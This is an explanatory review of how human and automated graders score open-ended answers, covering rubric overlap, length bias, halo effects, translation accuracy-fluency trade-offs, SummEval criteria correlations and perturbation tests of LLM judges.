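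Novelty is the hardest of the four to grade because it depends on what the reader already knows, and the grader usually sees only the question. For example, the definition of a recession as a fall in economic output is new to some pupils but not to economists.

Questions that can't be answered from the material given cause a different problem. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar et al., 2026) describes a photograph of a park bench and a question asking for the park's name. One answer explains that the picture doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. People preferred the honest answer, but an automated grader preferred the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the picture gave no clue.

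Zou and colleagues define informativeness as how much an answer adds to a minimal reply, such as facts, explanations or context. By that definition, the false answer is more informative. Under LLMEval's definition, the honest answer arguably deserves three stars because there is nothing more to tell, but a grader who reads the definition literally could give it one star for lacking the necessary information.

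### Correctness written into the scale

LLMEval's levels don't cover a complete answer that contains an error. Such an answer can't get three stars, because the top level requires correct information, but it isn't off-topic or insufficient either. Graders will probably give it two stars.

This wording is defensible, since a false train time leaves a passenger worse informed than no time at all, but the error already loses marks under accuracy. In LLMEval's second edition, a partly correct answer loses two of the 14 points under accuracy and one more under informativeness. If the grader takes "logically sound" in its technical sense, the answer loses a fourth point for the same error.

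The wording also makes the scores correlate before anyone grades an answer. Imagine a perfect grader and 200 answers, 140 of them correct and 60 partly correct. Half of each group gives sufficient information, so correctness and sufficiency are unrelated. The 140 correct answers get three stars for accuracy and the others two. For informativeness, only the 70 answers that are both correct and sufficient get three stars, and the other 130 get two. As shares of all the answers, 0.70 get three stars for accuracy, 0.35 for informativeness and 0.35 for both, so Pearson's correlation is

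$$r = \frac{0.35 - 0.70 \times 0.35}{\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30}\,\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65}} \approx 0.48$$

If the top level required only sufficient information, the correlation would be zero.

Two criteria that both include correctness also become correlated with each other. Suppose half the answers in every group have flawless reasoning, and a factual error also rules out the third star for logicality. Informativeness and logicality then correlate at 0.23, although sufficiency and reasoning are unrelated. The exact figures depend on the invented shares and on graders following the wording literally. But the rubric may cause part of any correlation in LLMEval's real scores, and better training for graders would not remove that part.

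### Length as a stand-in for information

Judging whether an answer is sufficient takes knowledge and effort, but its length is easy to see. Length is a reasonable clue to sufficiency, because an answer with more facts usually needs more words. LLMEval's first edition counted how often people and GPT-4 chose the longer of two answers. The paper gives totals for length differences of at least 100 and at least 300 characters, and the last two rows come from subtracting one total from the other.

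| Difference in characters | Grader | Chose longer | Tie | Chose shorter | Longer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more | People | 14,679 (51.4%) | 11,360 (39.8%) | 2,523 (8.8%) | 85.3% |
| 300 or more | GPT-4 | 5,606 (78.8%) | 538 (7.6%) | 970 (13.6%) | 85.2% |
| 100 to 299 | People | 17,855 (43.0%) | 19,035 (45.9%) | 4,605 (11.1%) | 79.5% |
| 100 to 299 | GPT-4 | 6,577 (69.2%) | 902 (9.5%) | 2,019 (21.3%) | 76.5% |

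With ties removed, people and GPT-4 chose the longer answer about equally often, so the stronger bias that Zhang and colleagues reported for GPT-4 comes from how rarely it called a tie. For the smaller differences, people chose the longer answer slightly more often than GPT-4 did.

Leaving out the ties also affects the comparison, because GPT-4 picked winners in many pairs that people probably called equal. If it agreed with people on every pair they decided, its remaining choices would be 27.4% of all pairs for the longer answer and 4.8% for the shorter. Since people called 39.8% of the pairs ties, GPT-4 would have chosen the longer answer in about 69% of those ties and the shorter in about 12%. That could be a bias toward length, or GPT-4 could have detected real differences that tired volunteers did not look for. The published totals are not enough to tell which, because they do not match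 GPT-4's verdicts with people's pair by pair.

Ties also affect rankings. LLMEval's points system gives one point for a win and half a point for a tie. When two answers differed in length by 300 characters or more, the longer one earned 0.71 points per comparison from people and 0.83 from GPT-4. When GPT-4 picked a winner, it preferred the longer answer no more strongly than people did, but it rarely called a tie, so length had a larger effect on its point totals.

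To separate length from quality, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length and showed automated graders each padded version beside the original. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded version more often than the original by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o had almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 favored the original by 12 points, but that is a difference of only six pairs and may be chance. Length seems to influence some graders more than others. All five graders chose a complete answer over a cut-off one at least 88% of the time, so a grader that rewards padding can still recognize missing content.

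Automated graders often pick the longer of two summaries, even when the difference in length is small. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four automated graders compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs with a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the summarizers had to keep to 10% of each article's length, the share fell to 57%. This made the comparison fairer by removing most of the differences in length, but it does not show that the graders no longer favored longer summaries.

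Evidence from ordinary, unpadded answers conflicts on whether graders favor longer ones. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for each of 21 automated graders. They warn against generalizing, because they used one prompt and one measure of length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a large effect of length for medical answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on one set of questions and 3.00 places higher in six-turn conversations. The analysis controlled for which model wrote the answer, but longer medical answers may also have been more complete.

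Studies disagree on whether automated graders favor long answers more than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogues, reports a length bias of 17.3% for automated graders and 12.9% for people. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues found that all six automated graders favored long answers less than people did on both of their benchmarks, one with scored answers and one with paired chatbot replies. Their results are statistical associations in existing data, and the differences between automated graders and people were not significant for technical questions.

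Experts also prefer longer answers. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written to different standards, and the better document was nearly always longer. The researchers then regenerated the worse document to be longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the better document in 70.3% of the original pairs and 43.7% of the altered ones.

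Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that does not, assuming that the alteration reversed only the first:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing was associated with length. The researchers do not call all of it bias, because a longer legal document may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may have changed more than the word count.

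Answers can also look informative for reasons other than length. Zou and colleagues measured how much less often automated graders agreed with people when people preferred the less informative answer. On one benchmark of questions about images, the gap was 59.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Making the answers equally long reduced the gaps only to 44.6 and 33.7, so most of the graders' preference for answers that looked more informative did not depend on length.

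## How strongly the criteria correlate, and how much of that is rater error

Answers that score high on one criterion usually score high on the others too. Part of this correlation reflects real differences in quality. A strong model makes fewer grammar mistakes and fewer factual errors than a weak one, so fluency and accuracy scores will correlate in a study that pools answers from both. Part of it comes from the rubric, because overlapping definitions make one fault lower the scores for two criteria. The rest is halo, the effect of a grader's general impression on the separate scores, and only this part is an error by the grader. Psychologists have long known about halo, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on it by Thorndike from 1920.

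### A model of the scores

Suppose a grader scores many answers for accuracy and fluency. Each score is the sum of three parts:

$$S_{ic} = T_{ic} + H_i + E_{ic}$$

Here $S_{ic}$ is the score of answer $i$ on criterion $c$, $T_{ic}$ is the answer's true quality on that criterion, $H_i$ is the grader's general impression of the answer, and $E_{ic}$ is noise, for example from a lapse of attention. $H_i$ has no subscript $c$ because it is the same for both criteria. We assume that $T_{ic}$, $H_i$ and $E_{ic}$ are unrelated to one another and that the noise on one criterion is unrelated to the noise on the other.

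Let $V_T$, $V_H$ and $V_E$ be the variances of the three parts, and let $C_T$ be the covariance between true accuracy and true fluency, which measures how much they vary together. The correlation between the two scores is then

$$r = \frac{C_T + V_H}{V_T + V_H + V_E}$$

The impression variance is in the numerator because the impression pushes both scores the same way. The noise variance is only in the denominator, so it pulls the correlation toward zero. If the true variance is 1, the true covariance is 0.3, and the impression and noise variances are each 0.5, the observed correlation is (0.3 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.40. The table compares this with other cases, all with a true variance of 1.

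| Case | True covariance | Impression variance | Noise variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True qualities alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Noise, no halo | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Noise and halo | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Noise, no halo, closer qualities | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Noise and halo, opposed qualities | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Halo doubles the correlation that this noisy grader would produce without it, from 0.20 to 0.40. That is only a little above the true correlation of 0.30, because noise lowers the correlation and offsets part of the increase. A grader with no halo would also produce 0.40 if the true qualities were more closely related, so we can't tell from the correlation alone how much of it is error. If the true correlation between accuracy and fluency is negative, halo can make the measured one weakly positive.

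Averaging several graders helps only if their impressions differ. With four graders who each form their own impression, the correlation between the averaged scores falls from 0.40 to 0.34, closer to the true value. If all four have the same impression, perhaps because they all like long answers, averaging removes noise but not the halo effect, and the correlation rises to 0.49.

The model also treats every general impression as unrelated to quality, which is too harsh. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, distinguishes valid halo from invalid halo. A good first impression can accurately predict the details, and suppressing it can then make the ratings worse. As an example of invalid halo, the study cites a case in which people who rated photographs of students expected the attractive ones to do better academically, but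 attractiveness did not correlate with the students' actual results.

### Averages and single sentences in translation

Translation researchers collected data on this question decades before chatbots. Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, reported an experiment for the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), the US National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed machine translation. Carroll chose two criteria, intelligibility and fidelity to the original, and argued that they were conceptually independent. A translation can read perfectly but contradict the original, or be unintelligible but faithful because the original was unintelligible too. Carroll still expected the scores to be related, since the second case should be rare.

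The experiment used six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by machines. Raters scored 144 sentences out of context on nine-point scales. They first judged how intelligible each translated sentence was without seeing the original, then read the original and judged how much it added to what they had understood. Carroll called this the original's "informativeness". A higher informativeness score means a less faithful translation. Eighteen Harvard students with no Russian used a careful English version as the original, and eighteen readers of Russian used the Russian text. Three raters from each group scored each version of each sentence, and nobody saw the same sentence in two translations.

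The students' average intelligibility ratings were between 7.36 and 8.30 for the human translations and between 4.73 and 5.72 for the machine translations. The average informativeness ratings, where a lower rating meant higher fidelity, followed almost the reverse pattern, so fidelity and intelligibility correlated almost perfectly.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each average covers 432 ratings, which removes nearly all the noise, and the six translations fall into two well-separated groups. Any two qualities on which human translators clearly beat the machines of the 1960s would have correlated strongly. The way fidelity was measured also creates some correlation, because a rater who cannot understand a translation is bound to learn something from the original.

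Single sentences followed the pattern less closely. The careful human translation contained "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", which the students rated 8.33 for intelligibility. But the original meant that not every machine is an automaton, and they rated its informativeness 5.67, which indicates that the translation had lost meaning. One machine translation contained the phrase "a right to call the given mechanism by an automatic device", and the students rated that sentence only 5.33 for intelligibility. But the original added nothing, and they rated its informativeness 1.00, the lowest rating they could normally give.

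Carroll mentioned only a few such sentences in the account for the committee, but "numerous" ones in the journal article. Only three raters per group judged each sentence, so some of these cases must be due to chance. Carroll estimated that, for the students, disagreement among raters of the same sentence made up about 28% of the variance in single ratings of intelligibility and 39% in single ratings of informativeness.

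Carroll concluded that ratings of intelligibility would be enough for most practical purposes, but recommended collecting both ratings in case some source of translations was especially likely to be unfaithful to the original. Current language models are such a source, because they usually write well even when they are wrong.

White's 2001 paper *Predicting Intelligibility from Fidelity in MT Evaluation* examined a larger set of data, the scores that the US defense research agency DARPA collected in 1994 for 1,800 translations into English from French, Spanish and Japanese. A hundred English speakers scored adequacy by comparing a translation with an expert one, and a hundred scored fluency. White wanted to know whether one score could predict the other, which would make automatic evaluation easier.

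White saw no reason why intelligibility and fidelity must go together. A program that printed President Bush's inaugural address whatever the input would be intelligible but unfaithful. The two should agree at the extremes, though. A page of random dots is both unintelligible and unfaithful, and a text originally written in English has no translation faults of either kind. Between the extremes, the relation might be nearly linear or much looser.

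The data did not settle the question. Fluency and adequacy rose together, but "with wild variation along the way". White did find that highly fluent translations were also adequate, though adequate translations were not always fluent. Translations that were fluent but wrong must therefore have been rare in 1994, while clumsy ones that kept the meaning were common. Language models have largely reversed this pattern, so a correlation from that period is weak evidence of how fluency and accuracy relate in their answers.

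### Why the relation can reverse

Two criteria can correlate positively across a whole collection of translations but negatively among the translations of each sentence, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) found this pattern for accuracy and fluency in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*. One of their examples has three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", scored out of 25 based on the errors annotators marked.

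| Verb in the German version | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| "gab" (gave) | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| "habe … ausgestellt" (have issued) | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| "stellte … aus" (issued, in a formal past tense) | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The most natural verb is the least exact, and the most exact version sounds stiff. The correlation between the two columns is −0.85. If a second, harder sentence also has three translations, each scoring eight points lower than its counterpart on both criteria, the correlation within that sentence is again −0.85, but across all six translations it is +0.92. The difference in difficulty between the two sentences outweighs the trade-off within each one.

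Lim and colleagues tested this on two collections with human scores. In the first, entries to the annual machine translation evaluation, accuracy and fluency correlated at 0.39 overall. In the second, translations by Russian learners, the overall correlation was close to zero (−0.09), possibly because most sentences had the maximum score on each criterion. In both collections, for most source sentences, accuracy and fluency correlated negatively across the translations of that sentence.

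Their theoretical explanation uses probabilities. The probability that a translation $y$ is right for a source sentence $x$ is proportional to the product of two terms:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

The term $p(x \mid y)$ stands for accuracy, since it is high if the source $x$ could be recovered from the translation $y$, and $p(y)$ stands for fluency, since it is high if $y$ is a likely sentence in its language. A translator chooses among good candidates, for which the product of the two terms is about the same, so a candidate that is higher on one tends to be lower on the other. In estimates from a translation model, the two terms did correlate negatively among translations of most single sentences, although they correlated positively across each of three collections, at 0.63 to 0.69.

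This argument may not explain the human scores, though. The strength of a sentence's trade-off in the model's probabilities was almost uncorrelated with its strength in the human ratings (0.003 in one collection and 0.022 in the other). The scoring could also cause the trade-off, because an annotator files each error under one heading. If competing translations of a sentence contain about the same number of errors, the one with more accuracy errors will have fewer fluency errors.

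*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) proves mathematically that accuracy and naturalness trade off, and demonstrates it with the entries to the 2024 evaluation. It recommends plotting systems on two axes instead of comparing them by a single number. It also explains why training a system to score well on an accuracy measure can first make its output more natural and then, if training goes too far, less natural. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that the tests researchers use to choose automatic translation measures favor adequacy because of the data they contain.

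Open-ended answers may behave similarly. Each extra detail in an answer about the seasons makes the answer more informative but could also be wrong. Accuracy and informativeness could therefore be negatively correlated among answers to one question from models of similar strength, even though they rise together across strong and weak models. A benchmark that reports one pooled correlation would hide this difference.

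### SummEval: experts, crowd workers and automated graders

Haldar and colleagues measured how closely scores on the four SummEval criteria matched within each group of graders. They took the median scores for two criteria, such as coherence and fluency, treated them as two graders' scores for the same summaries, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha. A high alpha means the group hardly distinguished the two criteria.

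Alpha averaged 0.45 over the six pairs of criteria for crowd workers and 0.05 for experts. The crowd workers' alphas were all between 0.36 and 0.57, which is close to scoring one quality four times. The experts' scores formed two groups, coherence with relevance (0.52) and consistency with fluency (0.43). Their alphas for the other four pairs were slightly negative, between −0.20 and −0.15.

Alpha exaggerates the difference, because it also falls when two criteria have different average scores. Suppose three summaries score 2, 3 and 4 for coherence and 5 each for fluency. Fluency doesn't vary, so it can't be negatively correlated with coherence, yet alpha (with squared differences) is −0.46. The experts' scores had a similar gap. In the 1,280 summaries that Haldar and colleagues used for training, the experts' median was 4 or 5 for 49% on coherence and 69% on relevance, but for 90% on consistency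 and 91% on fluency. The two groups found with alpha are coherence with relevance and consistency with fluency, so the negative alphas may only reflect this gap in scores. Crowd workers gave 4 more often than any other score on all four criteria, so such gaps lower their alpha only a little.

Differences in level do not affect rank correlations. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) averaged the SummEval scores for each summarization system and calculated Kendall's tau between the criteria. The table shows these figures beside the alphas.

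| Pair of criteria | Experts, alpha by summary | Experts, tau by system | Crowd workers, tau by system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and relevance | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Consistency and fluency | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Coherence and fluency | −0.17 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Coherence and consistency | −0.20 to −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Consistency and relevance | −0.20 to −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Fluency and relevance | −0.20 to −0.15 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
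| Average | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The experts' criteria are more closely related than the crowd workers' when scores are averaged by system, but less closely related when compared summary by summary. Some of the change comes from using tau instead of alpha, but averaging probably matters too. The experts could tell good systems from bad ones, and good systems were better at nearly everything, so the experts' averages agree across criteria. If a crowd worker's impression varied from one summary to the next without much relation to quality, most of that variation would cancel out over 100 summaries, leaving small differences between systems, partly obscured by noise.

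The crowd workers' high correlations between criteria at the summary level are therefore more likely to come from halo effects or carelessness than from real quality, especially since their average scores hardly correlated with the experts'. The experts' correlation between coherence and relevance may well be real, however, because a summary that selects the important points is easier to organize into a whole.

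Haldar and colleagues also tested two automated graders, which scored each criterion from a separate prompt. The average alpha between criteria was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, close to the experts' 0.05, but the individual pairs differed. Gemma 3's highest alpha was between coherence and fluency (0.53), which was slightly negative for the experts. Its lowest was between consistency and fluency (−0.42), which was positive for the experts. A difference in score level also explains part of that negative alpha, because Gemma 3 gave high scores for consistency and much lower ones for fluency. Qwen 3.5 scored consistency differently from the other three criteria, which were only weakly related to each other (0.23 to 0.28). The average absolute alpha was 0.34 for Gemma 3, 0.21 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.27 for the experts, against 0.45 for the crowd.

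*Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, first had crowd workers rate them on SummEval's four criteria. Agreement among the workers was close to zero, and they seemed to have trouble with the subtle differences between the criteria, so the study kept only coherence and consistency.

### Correlations in ratings of chatbot answers

A correlation can also fall because models improve. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a set of human ratings of chatbot answers for training chatbots, compares its ratings with those in an earlier set, HelpSteer. The table gives each criterion's Pearson correlation with the helpfulness rating, which is close to an overall judgment.

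| Criterion | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Coherence became a weaker predictor because stronger models wrote most of the newer answers. Nearly all of those answers were coherent, so the coherence scores had little variance to share with other scores. Correctness scores became more spread out over the same period, which helps explain why that correlation rose. The 0.94 correlation may have arisen because raters let their view of the whole answer decide whether it was correct, or because a wrong answer is of little help. The model of the scores gives the same correlation in both cases.

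Two criteria can correlate highly and still provide separate information. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) used five criteria to grade 210 attempts by AI agents at consulting tasks. The two most strongly correlated, data integrity and correct execution, had a correlation of 0.74, so either score accounts for 55% of the variance in the other. The study estimates that the five criteria measure two or three underlying qualities. It still found that each criterion contributed to decisions on whether to accept a report, because an attempt could fail on one criterion alone.

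### Testing for halo by changing the answer

The most direct way to detect halo is to change something that should not affect a criterion and see whether that criterion's score changes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two such tests. Crowd workers marked whether chatbot answers to three kinds of request (summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions) contained particular errors, such as factual mistakes or self-contradiction. Other workers gave each answer one score for overall quality.

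In the first test, some answers came from the right model but belonged to a different request. An answer about baking bread might appear under a question about bicycles. Raters should mark it as irrelevant but not as less factual, because the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Yet they reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the misplaced answers. They did not report more repetition, refusals or formatting faults. Repetition is easy to see, while checking facts takes effort, so raters may rely on their general impression where checking is hardest. Agreement among raters is consistent with this, since it was lowest for factual errors (0.64) and highest for refusals (0.94). Some raters may also have read "contradicts itself" as "contradicts the request", which would be confusion about the definition and not halo.

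In the second test, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively. They then compared the factual errors that crowd workers reported with the errors the researchers found themselves in a smaller sample, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, by crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, by the researchers |
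|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As answers sounded more confident, crowd workers reported fewer errors, while the researchers found more. Crowd workers reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate in the assertive answers, and at more than half the researchers' rate in the cautious ones.

The percentages in the researchers' column fit 6 errors in 48 answers, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57, which are few enough that the rise could be chance. Cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. The crowd workers' column is firmer because it covers up to about 300 answers for each instruction. An assertive tone lowered the number of errors crowd workers reported, but nothing suggests that it lowered the actual number. Averaging cannot remove this halo effect because many raters share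 it.

For almost every type of error, error ratings correlated more strongly with overall scores when the same workers checked an answer for errors and then scored it than when separate groups did the two tasks. Correlations are therefore likely to be stronger in studies where the same people give all the scores than in studies that divide the work.

Automated graders can produce halo in a way that people cannot, because a language model that writes several scores in one reply generates each score with the earlier ones in its context. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo score all four SummEval criteria in one reply and varied where coherence came in the order. The later coherence came, the less its scores agreed with the experts' scores.

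### Residual halo in essay scoring

Nobody can rewrite thousands of student essays to test for halo, so researchers on educational testing try to subtract the real quality and look at what is left. Sunkavalli did this for automated graders in August 2026. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the general quality of every essay, the severity of every grader and the difficulty of every criterion from all the scores together.
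2. Use these estimates to predict the score that each grader would give each essay on each criterion.
3. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one and divide by the usual size of a chance difference. The result is the standardized residual.
4. For one grader, correlate the residuals on each pair of criteria across all essays and average the results. Five criteria make ten pairs.

Suppose a grader scores one essay 40 points higher than predicted for grammar and 20 higher for argument, and another essay 40 lower and 20 lower. The residuals on the two criteria rise and fall together, as they would if the grader liked the first essay overall and disliked the second. A grader with no such general impression would be as likely to depart from the two predictions in opposite directions as in the same direction.

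The predictions come from a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for analyzing raters. It gives the odds of a score in category $k$ instead of the category just below it:

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the essay's quality, $\alpha$ the grader's severity, $\delta$ the criterion's difficulty, $\rho$ the effect of the particular run (each grader scored every essay at least three times), and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching category $k$. If the right side is 0, the two categories are equally likely, and if it is 1, the higher one is about 2.7 times as likely. The model assumes that scores are unrelated after accounting for these effects. Sunkavalli's scores badly violated that assumption, so Sunkavalli uses the model only to describe them.

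Subtraction matters because raw correlations between criteria are high for both automated and human graders. On the Brazilian essays, they were 0.48 to 0.79 for the automated graders and 0.64 for the human reference scores, mostly because good writers are good at several things. The residuals can still contain real links between criteria as well as halo, since grammar and vocabulary may be more closely related to each other than to argument. But they exclude any halo that all graders share, such as being impressed by a confident tone, because the model counts it as part of the essay's quality.

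Sunkavalli first compared the automated graders' scores on the Brazilian essays with trained human raters' scores on two sets of English essays, as planned before data collection. The automated graders' residual correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The human raters' were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled average of 0.15. The plan required the automated graders' average to be more than 0.10 higher, and the difference exceeded that threshold by 0.016.

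In that comparison, the language, essays and criteria differed as well as the grader. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven automated graders score the two English sets on the same criteria as the human raters, and estimated everything jointly for each set.

| English essays | Automated graders, range | Automated graders, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
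| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed. No automated grader had a higher residual correlation than the more halo-prone human on either set, and only two, both on set 8, had a higher one than the other human.

The human raters' figures changed just as much. Their same scores gave 0.00 to 0.26 when the model covered only human raters and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also covered the eleven automated graders. This is probably because the automated graders, which outnumbered the humans eleven to two, largely determined each essay's estimated quality. If a human rater thought an essay was better than the automated graders did, that rater's residuals would be positive on every criterion and look like halo, even if the human was right.

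Sunkavalli therefore calls the matter unresolved and does not conclude that automated graders show less halo than people. The second comparison was unplanned and came after an outside reviewer objected to a result that was already known. Sunkavalli admits that a clear failure of the first test might never have led to a check. Settling the question would take a new study that fixes its method in advance and has people and automated graders score the same essays on the same criteria.

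## Do automated graders apply the criterion they are given?

When an automated grader is asked to score fluency, its score may also depend on other qualities of the text, even if it closely matches experts' fluency scores. To test this more directly, some researchers damage one quality of a text and see which scores fall, while others examine the model's internal state just before it gives a score.

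### Agreement can hide the wrong measurement

Suppose experts score many answers for fluency, accuracy, logicality and informativeness. Each set of scores has a variance of 1, and every pair of criteria correlates at 0.6. One automated grader ignores the instruction to score fluency, averages all four qualities and reports the average as fluency. Its correlation with the experts' fluency scores is

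$$r = \frac{1 + 3 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{4 + 12 \times 0.6}} \approx 0.84$$

A second grader scores only fluency but makes random errors with a variance of 0.5, so its correlation is $1/\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 0.82. A benchmark designer who picks the grader with the higher correlation will choose the first one, which is not measuring fluency. The mistake will matter when answers are well written but false, because the chosen grader will take fluency points off them.

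Psychologists check tests for discriminant validity, meaning that the scores do not simply follow some quality other than the one the test is supposed to measure. Comparing correlations is only a weak check of this. If a grader's fluency scores correlate more strongly with experts' accuracy scores than with experts' fluency scores, something is wrong. But as *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) points out, a stronger correlation with the experts' fluency scores does not show that the grader judged fluency independently.

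Hu and colleagues found signs that GPT-3.5 confused the criteria when it scored the SummEval summaries. Its scores for one criterion sometimes correlated more strongly with the experts' scores for another than with their scores for the same one, and its written explanations included remarks about other qualities.

Agreement with people can also come from features that have little to do with quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), simple predictors that used only the surface form of two answers matched 67.4% of people's votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would match about half. A grader could therefore get part of its agreement on that benchmark without judging the content.

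### Damaging one quality at a time

Hu and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment to separate the criteria. They read about 300 papers, picked 11 common criteria and arranged them in a tree, with broad criteria containing narrower ones. Fluency contains grammaticality, for example. Faithfulness contains non-contradiction (nothing conflicts with the source) and non-hallucination (nothing goes beyond what the source can confirm). Text damaged on a narrow criterion should score lower on that criterion and on the broader ones that contain it, and its other scores should not change.

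The researchers started with 1,000 good texts: 200 news summaries, 200 summaries of conversations, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data tables. They damaged each text in 18 ways, each aimed at one criterion. To damage coherence, for instance, they swapped sentences or added the wrong connecting words. To damage informativeness, they deleted a sentence or replaced specific words with vague ones, such as "tablet" with "device". The graders wrote a short analysis of every version and then scored it from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged ten scores each time.

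They applied two tests to the change in score. In the directional test, damaging a text should lower its scores for the targeted criterion and the criteria that contain it. In the invariance test, the damage should leave scores for unrelated criteria unchanged. A grader that gives every text a 5 passes only the invariance test, while a grader that scores overall quality whichever criterion it is given passes only the directional test.

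To check which scores should fall, forty annotators compared damaged texts with their originals and judged whether the damaged version was better, worse or equally good on a given criterion. When they had detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases. The analysis kept only the combinations of damage and criterion on which the annotators and the tree agreed.

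The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell for five of the 18 kinds of damage. The originals scored around 5, so the largest possible fall was about 4 points.

| Damage | Aimed at | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Inverted word order | Fluency | 1.30 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
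| Swapped sentences | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Contradicted facts | Non-contradiction | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.49 | 2.52 |
| Deleted sentence | Informativeness | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Contradicting the source lowered a text's fluency score by 2.80 points, about three quarters as much as it lowered the non-contradiction score. Inverting the word order, which does make a text less fluent, lowered the fluency score by less than half as much. The coherence scores followed their criterion even less closely, falling by 2.91 points when a text contradicted its source and by only 0.15 when its sentences were in the wrong order.

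GPT-3.5 separated the criteria better when the fault was in the language. Spelling mistakes lowered the fluency score by 3.27 points and the faithfulness score by only 0.69. Similarly, invented details that did not conflict with the source lowered the non-hallucination score by 2.17 points and the fluency score by only 0.27.

The grader almost entirely missed other faults. Deleting a sentence lowered informativeness by 0.11 points. Reversing a statement with a single "not" lowered non-contradiction by only 0.61 points, although this creates a direct contradiction.

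GPT-4, which graded a fifth of the texts to save money, did better than GPT-3.5 on the directional test and worse on the invariance test. It reacted more strongly to faults. Deleting a sentence lowered GPT-4's overall quality score by 0.77 points, compared with 0.10 for GPT-3.5, and reversing a statement lowered it by 1.93, compared with 0.31. But GPT-4 also took points off unrelated criteria for bad grammar and contradictions. A grader that notices more faults is not necessarily better at matching them to the right criteria, and it has more chances to lower unrelated scores. Prometheus, an open model trained specifically for grading, did worst on both tests.

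### Definitions and instructions helped little

Badly defined criteria in the prompts could explain the confusion. Hu and colleagues tested this with five versions of each definition, from the bare name of the criterion to a description of every score. Annotators' verdicts matched expectations in 76.8% of cases when they had only the name and in 94.4% when they had detailed definitions.

GPT-3.5's scores were nearly the same with all five versions. The researchers suggest that it relied mainly on the criterion's name and what it had learned in training about words like "fluency". Detailed definitions did make its scores for different criteria a little less alike. But when the researchers removed the criterion from the prompt, GPT-3.5 still reacted strongly to bad grammar and contradictions. It therefore seems to react to these flaws by default, and a criterion in the prompt seems to override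 this only partly.

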